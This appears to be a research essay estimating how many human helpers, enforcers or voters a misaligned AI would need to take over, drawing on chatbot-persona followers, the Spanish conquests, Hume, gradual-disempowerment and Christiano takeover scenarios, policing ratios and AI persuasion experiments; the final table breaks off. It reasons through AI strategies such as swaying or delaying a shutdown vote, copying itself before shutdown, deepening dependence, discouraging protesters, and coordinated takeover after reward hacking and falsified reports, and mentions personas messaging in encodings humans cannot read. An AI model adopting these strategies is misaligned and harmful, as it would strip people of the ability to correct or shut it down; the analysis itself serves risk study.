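Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes people who come closer to being followers of an AI. During long conversations, some users had come to believe that they had awakened a conscious persona in a chatbot. Lopez, a software engineer, read hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. Most cases began with GPT-4o, around April 2025. Lopez has confirmed 115 cases and loosely estimates 2,000 to 10,000 in all. Among 190 million daily users, that would be about one in 95,000 to one in 19,000.

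These users spent a good deal of time on the personas. They posted manifestos that the AI had written, some of which were meant to end up in the training data of future models. They also campaigned for AI rights, shared prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and saved descriptions of their own personas so that these could reappear later. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes a Rolling Stone report that many of them worked together through Reddit and Discord.

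In one exchange, two personas began writing in an encoding that people cannot easily read, while their users presumably kept copying the messages back and forth. Those users knew they were helping an AI but probably didn't know what it was saying, so a devoted follower can also be an unwitting worker. Some personas also wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found very silly and barely realistic.

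One reader questioned the comparison with parasites, suggesting the users simply believed they were helping conscious beings in trouble. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part but thought the AI had also made people feel special. Either motive could lead people to do more than post online. But enthusiasm faded quickly. Many users returned to their old interests after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and others lost faith when the chatbot told them an obvious lie.

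Another reader thought that a million people might be affected, because most people never post anything. But silent believers do nothing for an AI, so the lower estimate is closer to the number of active helpers. If 10,000 people each gave an hour a day, they would together work as many hours as 1,250 full-time workers. The people affected spent almost all of their time on writing and sharing text. Those most likely to be drawn in were interested in mysticism, used drugs heavily or had a history of mental illness, so an AI could not rely on the group to include skilled workers such as electricians.

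The count does not show how many followers a deliberate recruiter could win. Lopez thinks the personas probably spread without a malicious plan, the way a successful chain letter does. A more capable AI could choose people with useful skills, start with small requests and pay their expenses. But it would still have to persuade them to spend months on hard or illegal work rather than just post a manifesto, and these cases provide almost no evidence about how many people would do that.

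### Allies with their own motives

Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru to argue that a small force can take over a much larger society without godlike technology. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Kokotajlo attributes their success to moderately better technology and skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. Similarly, he thinks an AI might need to be only somewhat more skilled than its opponents, and could act through human factions that take its advice.

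Local allies did much of the fighting. At the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. Tlaxcala's leaders first attacked Cortés's men, then decided the Spaniards would be useful allies. Cortés had to persuade a few rulers that an alliance would work, and they brought their armies. In Peru, a civil war had just divided the Inca empire, and several peoples under Inca rule joined the Spaniards against it.

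Critics objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease, since smallpox and other infections from Europe had devastated the local populations. He replied that even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have been hugely outnumbered. The critics answered that a society which loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its strength could fall by much more than its population. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only during periods of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests.

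Other readers thought Kokotajlo had underrated the technology, especially horses, which gave small groups of Spaniards a huge advantage in open battle. His strongest reply to the point about disease is that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, where disease gave him no such advantage. Three conquerors from one part of Europe are still a small sample, and Kokotajlo has worried that luck explains more than he allows. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s, but it modernised and kept its independence.

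The force that conquered Mexico was small only if Cortés's allies are left out. If Cortés had 900 Spaniards and 50,000 allies in the final siege, the Spaniards were less than 2 per cent of the force. The conquest is good evidence that a small group can direct a large coalition, but not that it can win without one.

An AI might find similar allies among governments, companies or political movements that want to defeat a rival. They could knowingly accept the AI's help because they expected to control it afterwards or thought their rival was the greater danger. Recruiting them needs less persuasion than asking people to support rule by an AI, since they already want to defeat the rival.

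Such allies can also change sides. Pizarro installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor, but Manco rebelled in 1536 after the Spaniards mistreated him. He besieged Cusco with tens of thousands of soldiers but failed to take it, partly because other Andean peoples fought for the Spaniards. A government that turned against its AI adviser could face the same difficulty if the AI was by then also helping that government's rivals.

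## Takeovers that need millions of people to go along

An AI with a few insiders, a hired workforce and an allied government would never ask most other people for anything. But it would still depend on their consent, at least until machines could replace them. Political writers have discussed this kind of dependence for centuries, and two recent accounts of AI risk describe how a population could give up control without being asked.

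### The compliance of the ruled

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, published in 1576, that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and would fall without being attacked if they stopped serving him. He thought they keep serving out of habit and because of patronage. The first generation submits to force, but he believed that people born later obey willingly because they have known nothing else. He also thought that patronage, rather than guards and sentries, keeps a tyrant safe. In his account, half a dozen favourites profit from the tyranny, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand under those, until much of the country has something to lose if the tyrant falls.

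In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that "Force is always on the side of the governed", so the few who rule have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of military despots. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

Hume divided opinion into two kinds. Opinion of interest is the belief that a government is useful, and about as good as any other that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is the belief that the rulers are entitled to power, or that owners are entitled to their property. He treated fear as secondary, because a tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength, and people fear him mainly because they expect others to obey him.

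An AI could satisfy the opinion of interest by running things well, without having to argue for anything. The opinion of right would be harder to satisfy, since Hume thought it comes largely from people's attachment to long-established governments. An AI would therefore do better to keep the old offices and work through them. Hume's point about fear assumes a ruler with one body and human guards. Automated enforcement would make that assumption false, which would remove much of the reason to think that every government rests on opinion.

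### Support, fear and inattention

People who go along with a government may support it, fear it or pay it no attention. Supporters campaign, report opponents and sometimes fight. To gain more of them, an AI would have to change what people believe or give them a reason to be grateful, so a great deal depends on what share of people it could win over. Frightened people obey because they expect to be punished if they refuse, even if they dislike the ruler. Keeping them afraid requires enforcers and a general expectation that most others will obey. Inattentive people can go along without believing anything in particular, and an AI that relied on them would want to avoid attracting their attention.

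All three groups behave in much the same way until conditions change. In another essay, Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and stays because he would drown if he left. When conditions change, supporters may defend a ruler in trouble, while frightened people stop obeying once the enforcers look weak, and inattentive people may turn hostile when they learn what has happened.

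Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 2 million support an AI's rule, 18 million obey out of fear and 80 million haven't noticed it. If better persuasion doubled the number of supporters to 4 million, the other 96 million would still be complying because they were afraid or hadn't noticed. But if a scandal caught the attention of one in ten of those who hadn't noticed, about 8 million people would be deciding whether to object, twice as many as the 4 million supporters.

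How people see the state also affects what kind of rule they will put up with. Stanford's *CDDRL Seminar Write-ups* summarise fieldwork in four Russian regions by the sociologist Natalia Forrat, who links how citizens see the state to the type of authoritarian institutions that develop. She concludes that authoritarian governments depend on everyday social relations as well as coercion. An AI that took over several countries might therefore need to rule each one differently.

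### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI has to plot. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and less visibly because the systems need human labour and thought to function. A government that needs healthy taxpayers and willing soldiers has reasons to look after them, whatever its leaders would prefer.

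As Forethought also suggests, this influence weakens once AI systems can replace strikers and supply a government's revenue. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing whatever the economy or politics already rewards, including things that harm the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could leave people unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

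Their account of the economy starts with two American figures. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. So most income goes to people who work, and most spending reflects what people want. Past inventions automated narrow tasks and workers moved on to other tasks, but AI might take over those as well.

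Competition would push companies to replace human workers with AI. AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them as soon as it has the computers to run them. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, while few comparable rules apply to AI. As people come to expect automation, they also have less reason to spend years learning a skill, so skilled workers become scarcer before AI is ready to replace them.

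This needs little persuasion, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose companies that let AI make their decisions start with 10 per cent of a market, and their sales grow by 10 per cent a year relative to those of companies that keep people in charge. They would have half the market after about 23 years and 90 per cent after 46. If their relative growth were 30 per cent, they would reach 90 per cent in 17 years. Managers who preferred human control would not have to change their minds, because they would run a shrinking part of the economy. The calculation assumes that customers don't mind AI making the decisions and that the law allows it.

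The warning signs might come late. In one simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse shortly before it can do every task. Until then, workers would have good reason to welcome AI. Even afterwards, people might stay comfortable for a time through investments or a basic income. They would have plenty of money but a falling share of economic power, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can no longer afford necessities.

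Culture could change in a similar way. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and AI-written stories and news cost little to produce. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could sustain an ideology by themselves. People would also have less time to learn to resist each new form of manipulation. Persuasion matters most in this part of the paper, but it is a by-product of competition for attention, and nobody has to direct it towards a takeover.

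Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. States that relied on human officials might fall behind rivals that relied on AI. Automated policing and surveillance would make protest less effective.

The outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* counts as a takeover, although each AI system may be doing what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It is therefore hard to say how many collaborators such a takeover requires, because there is no plan for them to join. It makes more sense to ask how many people would have to refuse to go along before the process stopped. That depends on whether they could stop others from going ahead without them.

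### A world too complex to oversee

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from similar conditions but expects a more abrupt change. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he imagined a world in which, before anything goes wrong, AI systems already run factories and data centres, write most software, make most trades and would fight any war. By then, people who still work in these fields depend on AI to tell them what is going on.

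Such a world would be hard for people to check. Christiano points out that most people already don't know how an Amazon warehouse works but trust that somebody does, whereas in his scenario there might be nobody who understands how things work. Since people could not judge an AI's decisions directly, they would train it by rewarding good results. Because everything would move quickly, other AI systems would do most of the monitoring and much of the policing.

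Training an AI on people's judgments of its results could reward it for flattering them, writing software that passes their tests without working properly, or falsifying the records they will look at later. When people catch it cheating, they mark the behaviour as bad. The AI may then learn to stop, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will find out. Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. In the second case, the reports would look good, so the public would be content and have no particular reason to become suspicious.

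One dishonest AI would not be very dangerous in this world, since the others could stop it or alert people, but many systems with the same fault would be. Each AI would behave well as long as it expected the others to side with humans, and would join a takeover once it expected them to join too. Officers deciding whether to join a coup face the same coordination problem. A takeover could be set off by a shock, such as a war that made it harder for people to respond, or one visible failure that convinced other systems that humans were losing control. The easier a joint takeover would be, the smaller the shock needed to start it.

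Christiano thinks that AI systems acting together could probably defeat humanity in such a world, even in futures that go well, where they would not want to. He called his conclusions speculative and put outcomes like these at "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely". He also thought that people would probably have been fine if every deep learning system had turned on them at the time of the talk.

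Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires no hostile AI, whereas Christiano's requires many AIs that turn hostile together. In both, millions of people hand decisions to AI because each handover saves money or effort. Doubling an AI's persuasiveness would therefore hardly change the result, though halving the cost of using AI might change it a good deal.

### Votes, property and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and include only feedback that makes matters worse. A society that was losing control would notice, argue about it and split into opposing camps. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt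 training data, and screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on its use. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect and that present protests are too small to stop AI. The striking writers had an advantage because the studios still needed people to write, but that could change. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether resistance comes early enough. Jedlička suggests it might, because people who expect very advanced AI could bring about a break in society before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity".

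He also expects some people to defend AI. Employees of AI companies and their suppliers would depend on it for their living, and could join the owners in a bloc of "AI-loyalists". This bloc closely resembles La Boétie's network of people who profit from a tyranny. Its members would not need an AI to persuade them, and they would have their own money and political influence.

Another objection is that people would still be able to vote. A majority could require human judges, tax automated companies or ban AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also think some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for their living, but it would need very little from them. That is a serious risk, but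 the payments would not make it inevitable that people lose control of the state. Voters could pass the tax and still protect elections, and they would have a strong reason to do both.

People might also keep their property. A pensioner with shares in AI companies could grow rich without working. Hume's essay partly supports this objection. He thought a government could last for ages even if wealth and power were in different hands, because a wealthy group with no recognised place in the constitution has no accepted pretext for taking charge and the public would not favour it. By that reasoning, AI systems that earned most of the money would not automatically rule. But Hume added that a wealthy group with even a small share of power can gradually extend it. Companies already own property, sue and lobby in their own names, so an AI that made a company's decisions would have a small share of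 power without any change in the law.

Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies. A country that kept people in charge could preserve knowledge and institutions that others had lost. But it would also face the competition between states that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so it might have to accept being poorer or weaker than its neighbours.

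Democracies that elected leaders have started to dismantle offer evidence on whether societies reverse course. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports a study by Sweden's V-Dem Institute of 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019, nearly 70 per cent of which ended in full authoritarian rule. Other studies found that most democracies that broke down this way eventually recovered, especially in the past 30 years. So people often fail to stop a gradual loss of power as it happens, but often recover from it later. These recoveries happened under human rulers who still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they are weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs them.

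### Ruling through existing officials

Germany's occupation of western Europe in the Second World War shows how a conqueror can use an existing government. Mazur (1997), in *Organisationsstrukturen der deutschen Besatzungsverwaltungen in Frankreich, Belgien und den Niederlanden*, describes how the Germans added their own administrations to the civil services of France, Belgium and the Netherlands. They wanted to use the local officials, and reorganised the services or replaced people where the arrangement did not work as they wished. According to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, generals headed the administrations in Belgium and occupied France, while a civilian commissioner who answered to Hitler ran the Netherlands.

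The Germans did not set up a formal occupation authority in Denmark. They worked mainly through their diplomatic mission and the Danish Nazi Party, according to a prosecutor's account in a Nuremberg trial transcript published by Harvard Law School. The diplomats, led from late 1942 by the Nazi official Werner Best, made sweeping demands more or less discreetly. Danish ministries and police went on working, so most Danes still dealt with Danish officials.

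A clerk who registered births before the German invasion could keep registering them afterwards without making a political decision. This made it easy to stay in the job, and officials who refused to work risked punishment by the German army. Officials could still cooperate to different degrees, and Mazur argues that the power of the SS and police to carry out measures against Jews depended partly on whether the local administration and society cooperated or resisted. A misaligned AI that controlled a national government could inherit its civil service in the same way, and might not need an occupying army if officials believed their orders were lawful. Officials would then be most likely to refuse its most extreme orders.

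Two later operations show roughly how many supervisors such an arrangement can need. In Cambodia in the early 1990s, 3,600 United Nations police officers supervised about 60,000 local ones, or roughly 17 each. After Germany's surrender, the United States created a police force for most of its occupation zone with one constable for every 450 German civilians. The figures for both operations come from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995), an article in an American military journal. Quinlivan judges the force in Germany adequate for its limited aims, such as keeping public order and controlling the black market. He writes that the force in Cambodia could not plausibly have coerced or protected anybody by itself.

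### How many enforcers a hostile population needs

Quinlivan argues that the number of troops needed to restore order in a country depends mainly on the size of its population, and much less on the number of guerrillas, because most of the force has to guard and control ordinary places. He measures the size of a force as the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in normal times. In Malaya in 1952, Britain and its local forces had more than 111,000 full-time personnel for 5.5 million people, or about 20 per 1,000. Northern Ireland had a similar ratio for over 25 years.

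The table applies his ratios to a country of 300 million and to a world of 8 billion.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Country of 300 million | World of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US zone of Germany after the surrender | 2.2 | 660,000 | 17.6 million |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 1.7 million | 46 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2 million | 53 million |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20 | 6 million | 160 million |

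If people everywhere resisted as they did in Malaya, an AI would need 160 million human enforcers. One large country alone would require 6 million, more than twice the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces. Quinlivan concludes that many countries are too large for outside forces to stabilise. No outside force could be large enough for the whole world, so most of the enforcers would have to come from the population they controlled.

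Hume's remark about the emperor's guards applies to every one of these enforcers. At 20 per 1,000 people, ruling by force would cut the number of people whose loyalty an AI needs by a factor of 50, but that still leaves millions. The AI could pay them and set some to watch the others. But they would have families among the people they policed, and they might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. So an AI could not rule a hostile world by threats alone until machines made up most of the force.

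Quinlivan calls his cases suggestive, and some did not succeed. In *Troop Density*, McGrath finds that the standard figure of 20 per 1,000 rests on questionable assumptions. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history with statistics, analysed 83 conflicts since the Second World War and found instead that outcomes closely followed the number of government troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won.

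The choice of measure matters a great deal. If one person in 10,000 took up arms, the world would have 800,000 insurgents, and ten troops for each would mean 8 million troops. If one in 500 did, the total would be 160 million troops, the same number that Quinlivan's highest ratio gives. An AI that talked half of the potential fighters out of fighting would halve the force it needed by the Dupuy Institute's measure, but would reduce it only a little by Quinlivan's unless the whole country became calmer.

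### The 3.5 per cent finding

People can also resist without weapons. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) popularised a finding by the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part. In the Philippines in 1986, for example, millions of people filled the streets of Manila, and the Marcos government gave way on the fourth day. In a country of 300 million, 3.5 per cent is 10.5 million people, which is more than the 6 million enforcers in the hardest cases and about 15 times the size of an ordinary police force.

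In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) calls the rule a tendency rather than a law. The rule describes participation at the largest single event in a sample of past campaigns. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population joined in at its peak, and most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 per cent. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as turnout and often precede it. Commons Library, a resource for activists, quotes an earlier warning by Chenoweth that the people in the streets are usually only a small, visible part of a movement's support. A movement that got 3.5 per cent to march without that wider support might achieve much less.

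Crabtree and Holbein (2026) dispute a broader claim from the same line of work, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, they repeated the analysis in the book that made the claim famous. They report that the book misstated some results in favour of its thesis, and that others changed when they modestly altered the statistical model. Their criticism is a reason to be careful with any exact threshold, but it doesn't show that large campaigns are useless, and they don't conclude that nonviolence backfires.

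The finding means that a few per cent of the population can be dangerous to an AI even if everyone else stays at home. The AI would gain more from keeping potential protesters passive than from winning admirers. If 3.5 per cent really were the limit and 4 per cent were ready to march, it would have to discourage one in eight of them. If 10 per cent were ready, it would have to discourage nearly two-thirds. Discouraging people may be easier than recruiting them, since the AI only has to make them doubt that others will turn up.

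However, the past campaigns faced rulers whose soldiers and officials could refuse orders. A crowd facing automated forces would have less effect. In the gradual scenarios, there might also be nobody to overthrow. Protesters could still demand laws that reserve certain decisions for people, but they would have to get them passed despite opposition from thousands of companies, and perhaps in many countries.

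### Close votes and contested shutdowns

Mass persuasion would matter most if the public faced a clear choice and was evenly divided. If 51 million of 100 million voters in a referendum favoured switching off a suspect AI, the AI could survive by getting slightly more than a million of them, about one in 51, to change sides. If 60 million favoured the shutdown, over 10 million would have to change sides, or one in six. An AI that talked to most voters every day might sway one in 51 without being extraordinarily persuasive, but swaying one in six would take a much larger effect. If the law let officials order a shutdown without a vote, the AI would do better to try to influence the officials.

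Public doubt could also delay a shutdown without a vote. Data-centre operators might hesitate to obey an order that half the country considered illegal, and each might wait to see what the others did. The AI might need only enough doubt to delay the shutdown, not majority support. A few weeks could be enough for it to copy itself elsewhere or for its allies to go to court.

Dependence works differently, because it changes what people choose even if their opinion of the AI stays the same. Let *b* be the probability that a voter gives to the AI seizing power if it stays on. Let *L* be the loss they would suffer if it did, and *D* the cost to them of switching it off. If a shutdown would remove the danger completely, the voter should support it when

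b > D/L

Suppose a voter thinks the danger is 10 per cent. While the AI only writes reports and answers questions, *D* might be 2 per cent of *L*, and the voter supports a shutdown. Once the AI also runs payments, hospitals and food deliveries, *D* might be 40 per cent of *L*, and the voter opposes a shutdown despite still thinking the danger is 10 per cent. To get the same result by persuasion while *D* was low, the AI would have had to convince the voter that the danger was below 2 per cent. If ordinary commercial decisions kept raising *D*, the AI would have less and less need to persuade anyone.

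If most people wanted to switch the AI off, whatever the consequences, but could not, the outcome would depend on force. An AI that relied on millions of human enforcers would then be in a difficult position, because they could read the same news as everyone else. It would have to keep persuading them or keep them afraid of one another. It could ignore the enforcers' opinions as well as the public's only if enforcement were automated.

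## What persuasion experiments show at each of the three scales

Since late 2024, researchers have had chatbots argue with tens of thousands of volunteers about politics, charity and money. These experiments are fairly similar to swinging a close referendum, where an AI might need to change one mind in fifty. They are very different from recruiting a particular general, who would himself have to agree.

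### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Science published the paper in December 2025 (University of Oxford, 2025). In the experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. For the best combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

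Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training adding about 1.6 points. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. Instructing it to pack the conversation with facts increased persuasion more, although about 30 per cent of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained.

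*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with human persuaders on video. In two experiments with 10,417 people, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a teacher's three-minute account of why he supported cheaper tuition for undocumented students, and no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. In the experiment with the teacher's video, about 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. But the people on video could not answer objections, so the experiments did not show how persuasive a chatbot would be compared with a skilled person in conversation.

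### Debate champions and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders. The 6,923 participants exchanged messages with either an AI or a human without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat.

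| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. An official who trades short messages with an AI between meetings would give it little chance to use this advantage.

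In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donors received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

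### From percentage points to voters

A 12.9-point rise in average agreement would move 12.9 per cent of people across the midpoint, from opposition to support, if ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved up by the same amount. Fewer would cross if most people held strong views. Chen and colleagues also counted supporters directly and found that the chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. For issues of this kind, it is therefore reasonable to assume that each one-point rise in average agreement wins over about one voter in a hundred.

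The table applies it to a country of 100 million voters. The 12.9 and 40 per cent figures come from the experiments, and the other shares are invented.

| Step | Share kept | Voters who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Every voter talks to the AI just before voting | 12.9% | 12.9 million |
| Only half of voters use that AI | 50% | 6.45 million |
| Only a fifth of those users discuss the vote at length | 20% | 1.29 million |
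| They do so a month before the vote | 40% | 516,000 |
| Rival campaigns cancel half of what remains | 50% | 258,000 |

In the earlier example of a referendum on switching off a suspect AI, 51 million voters favoured the shutdown, and the AI needed slightly more than a million of them to change sides. It would win if the conversations took place just before the vote and there was no rival campaign. If the same conversations took place a month before the vote, it would get about half the votes it needed, and if they took place ten months before, it would get fewer than a fifth.

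If 60 million voters favoured the shutdown, the AI would need more than 10 million to change sides. If 90 per cent of voters used it and 80 per cent of those discussed the vote with it the day before, it would move 9.3 million. With the 15.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for the most persuasive combination, it would move 11.4 million and win. The extra persuasiveness adds less than a quarter to the number of voters moved, whereas the wider reach multiplied it by seven. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* similarly argues that mass influence depends on how many people a message reaches as well as on its effect on each of them.

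Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost a campaign $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by conventional methods. Persuading a million voters with a chatbot would therefore cost $48 million to $74 million. But the researchers thought campaigns could not yet get enough people to talk to a political chatbot, and concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracy. An AI that already talked to most voters every day would not have trouble reaching them.

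Voters might also be warier of an AI arguing for its own survival. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI, but it had nothing to gain from the policy. The experiments did not test whether an AI could persuade its opponents to stay home instead of protesting.

### From a pound to months of work

The donation result is more relevant to recruitment than a change of opinion, because people gave up money. But they gave only part of a £1 windfall, in a few seconds, to a respected charity. An effect that disappears within five months would not keep a volunteer on a two-year project unless the AI kept renewing it.

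*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, but raised donations by only about 8 pence. The action most like work was a tedious task in which people could click a screen up to 100 times to earn money for a cause. The conversations increased clicks by an average of 2.3, and this increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

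The AI moved people to act mostly when they already supported the cause, but it changed opinions mostly among people who didn't. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An AI seeking thousands of helpers would therefore do better to start with people who already sympathise with it, such as the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, than to try to convert its opponents. Better technique might add little, since eight persuasion strategies all raised petition signing by 16 to 24 points.

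Results also vary with the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI had a hidden goal, and the researchers compared its effects with those of one-sided information cards. On public policy, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition but not reliably more willing to donate. On investments, it got more people to stake their bonus. On food supplements, it changed some beliefs but neither of the two actions the researchers measured. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

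Suppose an AI needs 5,000 workers, and talking to people raises the share who sign a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The AI would get 5,000 extra signatures from about 25,000 conversations. If one in a thousand of those extra signers would also work on the project for two years, finding 5,000 workers would take about 25 million conversations. The one-in-a-thousand rate is a guess, and no experiment has produced a figure to replace it. The calculation applies only to volunteers, not hired workers.

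### One particular official

An average effect of 12.9 points could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that about a quarter moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move at all. An experiment cannot easily distinguish these cases, because each person either has the persuasive conversation or doesn't, and nobody can observe what the same person would have thought in the other case. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 groups by age, politics and other characteristics, and found that the AI was more persuasive than humans in nearly all of them. These results are also averages, so they may not predict the effect on a general, who is not a typical member of any of the groups.

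Among individuals who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders. Some might have changed their answer anyway. If an AI had a 48 per cent chance of persuading each of five officials, and they decided independently, its chance of persuading all five would be 2.5 per cent. At 34 per cent each, it would be 0.5 per cent. The chance of persuading an official to help an AI seize power would presumably be much lower, since the official would be risking prison.

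But an AI could spend months on one official instead of 14 minutes. The closest experiment is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of scams in which criminals befriend or court people online before stealing from them. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent for the human. The experiment lasted much longer than the others, but with so few volunteers the true gap could be far smaller or larger. The volunteers were also not powerful officials with colleagues to consult.

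### The most susceptible one in ten thousand

If an AI needs only one helper, who could be anyone, the average person's response hardly matters. If one person in 10,000 would do almost anything a chatbot asked, the four experiments with debaters and canvassers, which had 6,923 participants in total, had only about an even chance of including such a person. If one did take part and their rating rose from 0 to 100, the average in a group of 10,000 would rise by 0.01 points, well below these experiments' margin of error of about 1.5 points.

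An experiment in which nobody agreed would not rule such people out either. If none of *n* randomly chosen participants does something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. With 6,923 participants, that is about one in 2,300, which would be about 82,000 of the 190 million people who used ChatGPT daily in 2025. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 participants, all of whom refused.

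### The same improvement with different required numbers

In the donation experiment, the AI's effect was about 3.2 times the canvassers'. Suppose, for illustration, that the same ratio held for recruiting helpers, with a human converting one person in 10,000 and an AI converting 3.2. Suppose also that each could approach up to 20 million people, who decide independently. If nobody reported them, the human would get about 2,000 helpers and the AI about 6,400. The last two rows of the table instead assume that one person in 1,000 reports the approach and that a single report ends the plan.

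| What the plan needs | Chance with a human recruiter | Chance with an AI |
|---|---|---|
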